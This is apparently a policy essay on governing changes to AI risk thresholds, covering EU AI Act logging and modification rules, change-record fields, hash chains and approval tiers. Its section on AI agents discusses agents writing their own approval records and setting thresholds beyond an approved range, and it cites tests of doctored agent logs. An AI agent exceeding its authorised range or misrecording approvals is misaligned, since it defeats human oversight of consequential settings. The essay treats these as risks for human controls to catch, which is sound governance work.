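The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes police searches like those British forces run. The minimum log covers the time of each use, the database searched, the input images that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't include the match threshold or the images from searches that found nobody, so an investigator couldn't use it to work out how many true matches a stricter threshold had lost.

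A provider's technical documentation is closer to a change record. It must explain the main design choices, their rationale and any trade-offs, and describe the system's accuracy and the relevant changes the provider has made during the system's life. Test reports must be dated and signed by whoever is responsible. The provider keeps all this for ten years after putting the system on the market. Authorities can request it, but the people the system makes decisions about generally can't.

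The logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 could fill some of the gaps. It describes how AI systems should log events and what the entries should contain. It became a draft international standard in 2025, and the European standards bodies planned to adopt it. Following a standard gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance only after the European Commission has cited the European version in the EU's Official Journal, which it doesn't appear to have done. Until then, each provider has to decide whether to log a change to a risk threshold.

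### When a change needs a fresh assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this itself. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

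A provider can therefore assess a range of thresholds in advance, much as a device maker can under an FDA change plan. If the documentation covers every cutoff from 2% to 6%, a move from 3% to 5% is not a substantial modification. If it covers only 3%, the move is a substantial modification when it affects compliance, for example by making the system less accurate than it should be.

A deployer who makes a substantial modification legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the assessment and technical documentation. Deployers therefore have a strong reason to stay within the range of thresholds the provider assessed, and providers have a reason to make that range wide. But a very wide range would defeat the purpose of the assessment, since a provider that assessed every cutoff from 1% to 50% would have approved almost any balance of false positives and false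 negatives.

### Moving a cutoff from 3% to 5%

Suppose a public ambulance service in the EU uses software that estimates the chance that a caller's life is in danger. The service sends an ambulance immediately if the estimate is at least 3%, then raises that cutoff to 5% because it is short of crews. With the earlier invented figures for 100,000 cases, it would send 5,100 fewer immediate ambulances and miss 400 emergencies instead of 200.

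SB 53 would not apply to the service, even if it were in California, because the service isn't a frontier developer. If the software ran on a model from OpenAI, the law would still cover only OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risk. It wouldn't cover a customer's cutoff, and it probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's own moderation cutoffs unless the framework mentioned them.

Under the AI Act, whether the service has to *record* the change depends mostly on whether the provider's software logs changes to settings. If it does, the service must keep the entry for at least six months, so a family that complained eight months after a death might find that the service had lawfully deleted it. If the software doesn't log such changes, the Act doesn't clearly require the service to record them elsewhere.

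The service would have no general duty to justify the change. It must follow the provider's instructions, and a cutoff within the permitted range complies with them. As a public body, it must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, including the risk of harm to the people affected, before first using it. It must update that assessment if it considers that something in it has changed. Doubling the number of missed emergencies should count as a change in the risk of harm, but the service makes that judgment itself, and the Act requires an updated description, which need not include the reason for changing the cutoff.

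The service must report the results of its first impact assessment to the market surveillance authority, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to send updates. It must also inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health or safety. A manager who raised the cutoff knowing that the service would miss more emergencies might well think there was such a risk, or might regard the extra risk as a normal result of having too few crews. Callers can learn that the service uses AI, and some may be entitled to an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them, but they have no right to be told that the cutoff was recently raised.

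The answers change if 5% is outside the range that the provider assessed and documented before the crew shortage began. The miss rate has risen from 10% to 20%, so an authority could reasonably conclude that the system no longer complies. The service would then become the provider of a modified system, and would have to document the new cutoff, carry out a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database. The same edit could require almost no paperwork if 5% were within the range.

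If the service installed its software before December 2027, the high-risk rules wouldn't apply immediately unless the software's design changed significantly, and moving a cutoff probably doesn't count as a design change. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

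## What a change record for AI systems should require

Under the EU's AI Act, an ambulance service could raise its cutoff, double the number of emergencies it misses and never have to record why. A rule to close that gap could take most of its requirements from existing rules and guidance. Trading firms already have to record who approved a change, laboratories have to record the reason, and FINRA advises brokers to make sure temporary limits end. Requiring an operator to estimate how a change will affect errors and then check the estimate has much less precedent. The argument for that requirement rests mainly on cases such as ICE's, where no estimate is known.

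### The fields of a record

A rule from the FCA, one of the British regulators that fined Citigroup, comes close to a legal minimum. A firm that trades by algorithm must keep records of any material change to its software, showing what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The rule doesn't require the firm to record the reason for the change or its effect.

Ojewale and colleagues go further in the ledger they propose for language models. Every entry has fields for the model and the deployment, and entries for approvals also include the rationale, any conditions and links to the evidence. A waiver of a normal control can have a time limit.

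The table applies a longer list of fields to the invented platform that raised its threshold from 3% to 5%. Suppose that 20,000 of its 100,000 monthly cases, including 200 of the 2,000 harmful posts, are posts in languages other than English. The last column shows whether each field has a precedent in a rule, a regulator's advice or published research, or is inferred from the cases.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
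|---|---|---|
| Old and new value | 0.03 → 0.05 | Rule |
| Model version and population | Version 4.2; all posts screened in February | Research |
| What a flag does | Sends the post to a reviewer (unchanged) | Inference |
| Expected operating point | Misses 10% → 20% (200 → 400 a month); false positives 10% → 5% (9,800 → 4,900) | Regulator's advice |
| Expected misses by group | English 9% → 17% (170 → 310); other languages 15% → 45% (30 → 90) | Inference |
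| Reason | Reviewers can handle 6,500 flags a month and were getting 11,600. Nobody has changed their view of how bad a miss is. | Rule |
| Proposer | Head of review operations | Rule |
| Approver | Chief risk officer | Rule |
| Dissent | The languages lead would keep 3% for posts not in English, at a cost of 1,400 more reviews a month | Inference |
| Start and expiry | 1 March, 09:00; ends 31 May unless renewed | Regulator's advice |
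| Rollback | Return to 3%, which needs no new approval | Regulator's advice |
| Measured operating point | About 420 misses in March (likely range 220 to 620), from checking 4,000 unflagged posts | Inference |

The overall miss rate doubles, but in languages other than English it triples. Keeping the old threshold for those posts would catch 60 more harmful ones, but would take about 23 reviews for each one. The chief risk officer might reasonably decide that is too many. With the dissent on record, a later reader can tell that someone raised the option.

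Separate thresholds can work well. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) describes a hospital model whose update pushed patients without laboratory results down the alert list. A separate threshold for those patients brought the share the list caught back up to 18.7%, compared with 18.8% under ordinary retraining. The share caught among all admitted patients fell only slightly, from 38.4% to 38.1%. The fix was less complete for Black patients, whose rate stayed at 11.7% instead of 14.2%, so the effects of a fix also need to be checked for each group. Separate thresholds by race or sex can also be unlawful in fields such as lending.

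The measured range in the last row is wide because harmful posts are rare among unflagged ones. An operator should still record the range, or write "unknown" if it has no usable estimate, so that readers don't mistake a guess for a measurement.

### Linking each decision to its settings

The system should log every decision with a reference to the settings in force. Software first collects all the settings that affect decisions into one file, including the threshold, the model version, any caps and the action that follows a flag. It then computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The approver signs off on that hash. Each server computes the hash of the settings it has loaded and logs it with the score, the action and the time. An investigator can then trace any decision to its settings and their approval.

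OPA, a program that checks requests against an organisation's rules, already logs the version of the rules behind each result, but its logs lack the model's details and any human override, according to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*. The same paper suggests saving storage by keeping fuller records only for high-stakes decisions and a sample of cases above a threshold. An operator that does this should still keep the score of every case for replay.

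Each server must compute the fingerprint itself because a change may reach some servers an hour later than others. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue more generally in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that records should capture what actually happens, since daily practice often departs from written procedure. They base their approach on English administrative law, in which judges mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right.

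A separate program should also compare the live settings with the latest approved ones every few minutes. This would have exposed Two Sigma's parameter edits without anyone reading a ticket. The US standards institute NIST includes similar duties in its catalogue of security controls. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organisation should review and approve changes to a system before implementing them, keep records and monitor what happens. Another control, reproduced on the site Open Security Architecture, requires two people to authorise changes to chosen components.

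Someone could still loosen a threshold just after one comparison and restore it before the next. This would show up in the stamps, because the decisions made in between would have a fingerprint that matches no approval.

### Replaying past cases

Before anyone approves a change, the proposer should use software to apply the old and new thresholds to a recent month's stored scores and list the cases whose outcomes differ. For the platform, these are the 5,100 posts that score between 3% and 5%.

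Reviewers then have to read some of these posts to find out how many are harmful. Berlin gives a rule of thumb for the size of the sample. To measure a small share p to within a fraction r of its value, with about 95% confidence, the operator needs roughly

n = 4 / (r² × p)

cases. If about 4% of the posts are harmful and an error of half that figure is tolerable, n is 4 / (0.25 × 0.04), or 400. Suppose the reviewers find 16 harmful posts among the 400. The change will then add somewhere between 100 and 300 misses a month. Halving the uncertainty would take 1,600 reviews.

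An operator can also use replay to settle an individual complaint, but if the model has changed as well as the threshold, the operator needs the original inputs and the old model to reproduce the score.

Replay results can be wrong if people would have behaved differently under the other setting. Reviewers with 11,600 flags to check may make more mistakes than reviewers with 6,500. If so, the old threshold would have caught fewer harmful posts than it did in the replay.

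### What a hash chain can detect

An operator under investigation has a motive to rewrite its own records. A hash chain makes this harder by giving each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ record_i)

Here H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. Ojewale and colleagues have published a small software library that uses this method. For the first entry, which has no previous fingerprint, the library uses the word "GENESIS" instead.

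Suppose entry 7 shows the threshold going from 0.03 to 0.05, and a manager later edits it to read 0.04. Anyone who recomputes h_7 from the edited text gets a different result from the stored one. If the manager replaces the stored h_7 too, the check fails at entry 8, because the software computed h_8 from the original h_7. Deleting entry 7 also makes the check fail at entry 8. The checking software in *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports whether it found a gap in the numbering, a wrong predecessor or altered contents.

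A manager who controls the whole log can recompute every fingerprint from entry 7 onwards so that the forgery is consistent, or delete the newest entries. An outsider can detect either only with a copy of the latest fingerprint made before the tampering. The operator should therefore send the latest fingerprint to an auditor or a timestamping service every day. Without an outside copy, an auditor still has to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out. The EU AI Act's logging rule doesn't require this kind of cryptographic protection, according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026).

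A hash chain cannot reveal a change that nobody entered in the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this by adding a hash chain to a program that runs AI agents and writes their logs. They made the program leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and the chain passed its check in all 28. In a later test, comparing the program's log with a second log kept outside the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

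Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that the second log is necessary. Two different histories can leave identical entries in an operator's log. In one, somebody approved every change. In the other, an engineer also made an unapproved change and left it out of the log. A test based only on the log must give the same result for both, so it can never reliably confirm that somebody approved every change. The claim is easier to disprove, because one unapproved change in the log is enough if the record of approvals is complete.

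*Mandato* (2026) describes an auditor using a chained log to verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. Zhao's argument implies that the auditor can verify completeness only for events that reached the log. For threshold changes, the server stamps can act as the second log, provided a different team controls them.

Neither log can be used to detect a false reason. If U.S. Bancorp had kept its committee minutes in such a log, they would have passed every check even though they contained a pretext for ending its tests.

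### Approval according to effect

The approval a change needs should depend on how it affects people, not on how far the threshold moves. EU rules for banks' capital models already work roughly this way. Material changes need permission, and the European Commission set out two levels below that, with lesser changes needing notice beforehand and the smallest needing only periodic notice afterwards. In March 2026, the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* proposed relying more on measured effects. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach*, most changes would count as material only if they exceeded a quantitative limit, but a complete redesign would always count. One aim, according to the Council of the EU, is to reduce the number of changes that count as material.

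A similar scheme for AI thresholds could look like this. The percentages are illustrative. An operator with few cases would also need a minimum count, since going from two misses to three is a 50% increase.

| Expected rise in misses or false positives, overall or in any group | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | A second member of the proposer's team |
| 5% to 25% | A named person outside the team |
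| Over 25%, or any change in what a flag does | A senior officer, after an independent check of the estimate |

The move from 3% to 5% doubles misses, so it would go to the senior officer. To catch a series of small edits, the operator should measure each rise in misses from the last operating point the senior officer approved, much as the FDA wants device makers to compare each update with the original.

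A senior officer could also approve a range in advance, as the FDA does for device makers. The range should limit the error rates as well as the threshold, because limiting only the threshold would offer little protection after a change of model. For example, staff could use any threshold between 2% and 4% as long as misses stay below 15% overall and 20% in every language.

Emergency changes need a faster route, but they should still be recorded. Older NIST guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*, includes emergency changes in the normal control process. A single on-call approver other than the proposer could accept a change within minutes if the request included the old and new values, a one-line reason and a 24-hour expiry. The estimate of the change's effect could be added the next day. If nobody renewed the change before it expired, the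 threshold would return to its old value.

An automatic return to the previous setting could be dangerous if, say, a wave of fraud was still under way, so the software should warn the setting's owner a few hours before. A second renewal should require the senior officer's approval. Otherwise, staff could keep an emergency setting in place for months by renewing it every morning.

### When a model update moves the error rates

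A model update may need approval even if nobody edits the threshold. The operator can check whether it does by keeping a set of harmless cases and rescoring them after every update. By Berlin's formula, measuring a 5% false-positive rate to within a quarter of its value takes 4 / (0.0625 × 0.05), or 1,280 cases.

Shire and Kim tested a check that estimates the new false-positive rate from the average and spread of the stored cases' scores. In their first batch of updates, it flagged 92% of the model-layer combinations where the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the combinations where the rate had doubled or halved.

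After an update like this, the threshold that restores the approved error rates may be very different. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), the threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied by more than a factor of three across six models. It therefore makes sense for the approver to fix the error rates and let staff adjust the threshold to match. The operator also needs a set of known harmful cases to measure the miss rate, which can still be higher after the false-positive rate is restored. If no threshold meets both limits, the update should go through the same approval as an edit with the same effect on error rates.

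### Changes by AI agents

Suppose an AI agent that manages the platform's review queue proposes raising the threshold from 3% to 5% in response to the backlog. The record should name the agent and its version as the proposer, and a person as the approver. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that the record should include both identities and that software should write the entry when the event occurs, not reconstruct it later.

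An agent shouldn't write the only record that its action was approved. In Zhao's invented example, an agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the server that issues permissions has no permission covering that recipient and document. The logged click is therefore weak evidence that anyone authorised the email.

Before an agent changes a risk threshold, a permission service outside the agent's control should record a person's approval of the exact change. The approval should specify the setting, its old and new values, the model version, and a time limit, such as a change from 0.03 to 0.05 within the next hour. The configuration service should reject any other change, so an agent with approval to set 0.05 couldn't set 0.06. The configuration service should also write its own entry when the change takes effect.

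An agent that adjusts thresholds many times a day would make more changes than a person could properly review, and Zhao warns that approving actions one at a time may lead people to accept them automatically. A person can instead approve a range of thresholds, with limits on the error rates and an expiry date, and is then responsible for every change the agent makes within that range. If the agent sets a threshold outside the range, whoever runs the permission service has to explain how that happened.

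A second agent shouldn't count as the independent approver, particularly if it runs on the same model and may share the first one's mistakes. It could still help, for example by rerunning the replay and looking for errors in the estimate. The human approver should write the reason in their own words, since it is easy to accept an agent's fluent justification without thinking.

### Settings in the form of words

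Some tolerance parameters are written as sentences rather than numbers. For example, a prompt may tell a language model to escalate "serious" threats to a person, and deleting the word "serious" could greatly increase the number of cases escalated. Ojewale and colleagues recommend versioning prompts and safety policies so that each change can be traced to a person and a time. The record should therefore contain the full old and new text, which OpenAI's public account of its police-referral criteria lacks.

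The operator can estimate the effect of a change in wording by running the old and new wordings on the same stored cases. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the operator should also run the old wording twice. Suppose the two runs of the old wording disagree on 15 of 500 cases, and the old and new wordings disagree on 60. Random variation probably explains only about a quarter of those 60 disagreements. If people apply the policy, reviewers who don't know which cases caused trouble can do the same test.

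The model version also matters, because a new model may interpret the same sentence differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined models that judge other models' work. Changing the judge's version flipped more verdicts than rerunning the same version did, by 12, 35 and 14 points in three model families. An operator that updates its model should therefore repeat the test even if the prompt hasn't changed.

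### Objections

Operators can record a threshold without publishing it, so the risk of evasion is not a reason to leave it out of the record. Operators often say that disclosing a threshold would help people evade it. This is a strong argument against publishing the thresholds of fraud and spam filters, whose targets can adjust their behaviour until they get through. It is weaker for a police face search, since a suspect has little control over how closely a CCTV image matches an old photograph.

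An operator can keep a record secret and still let outsiders check later that it hasn't been changed, by publishing a cryptographic hash of it now. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar method for companies that share a supply chain, using signed references that an auditor can verify without seeing the contents. A threshold with two decimal places has only about 100 possible values, so an evader who knew the rest of the record could hash it with each value and look for a match. Adding a long, secret random number to the record before hashing prevents this. The operator could also publish its error rates, so that the public can see how many people it wrongly flags without fraudsters learning which score to stay below.

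Privacy is a harder problem, mostly for the log of decisions. A change record contains little personal data beyond staff names, but replaying decisions requires keeping risk scores for huge numbers of people who did nothing wrong. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records can attract police and surveillance agencies, and that collecting too much can make a system harder to understand. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will use them.

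An operator can reduce the risk by storing a case number, the score and the settings fingerprint separately from the content, and deleting the content sooner. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the sensitive data instead of the encrypted data, so the chain still passes its check after an operator erases the data. Nobody can judge whether an unflagged post was harmful once its content is gone, so the operator should review its samples before the deletion date. Ojewale and colleagues add that employers shouldn't use these logs as an excuse to watch their staff, and that looking at the logs should itself leave an entry.

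Requiring approval will delay some urgent fixes, even with an on-call approver, and ten minutes matters when a faulty update is suspending thousands of innocent users. The operator can avoid most of this delay by approving a rollback setting along with the original change, so that an engineer can restore that setting immediately and explain afterwards. Switching off an automatic action is also usually safer than choosing a new threshold under pressure, but not if the action is sending ambulances.

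The cost to small firms depends partly on what they record. The Alan Turing Institute warns that full audit trails of model development can take up terabytes, slow development and require custom software. Threshold records are far smaller. At 100 bytes a decision, the platform's stamps would take up 10 megabytes a month, and the records of its two changes a year would fit on a few pages.

Staff time is the main expense. A firm of three people may have nobody independent to approve a change, and too few cases to measure error rates by group. It could ask a client or an outside adviser to approve the largest changes, and write "too few cases" where that is true. Many small firms buy their software, so a law could require the vendor to supply the stamps and the replay tool, which it would build once for all its customers.

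The hardest objection to answer well is that people will write whatever looks good in the file. Buta, writing for a pharmaceutical engineering society, says many teams treat the FDA's audit-trail clause as a checkbox they can tick by logging who changed what and when. Employees may fill a compulsory reason field with only a stock phrase, and they may keep their doubts out of a dissent field that a court could later read.

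An operator can make it riskier to give a false reason for a change by requiring each reason to include a prediction. The prediction should be specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "reviewers will clear the queue within two days, and misses will stay below 400" rather than "improves efficiency." An auditor can then compare the predictions with the measurements and ask about proposers whose predictions are always wrong in the same direction. A proposer could still hide the real motive behind an honest-looking prediction. An investigator would need evidence from outside the change record to discover this, as prosecutors had at U.S. Bancorp.
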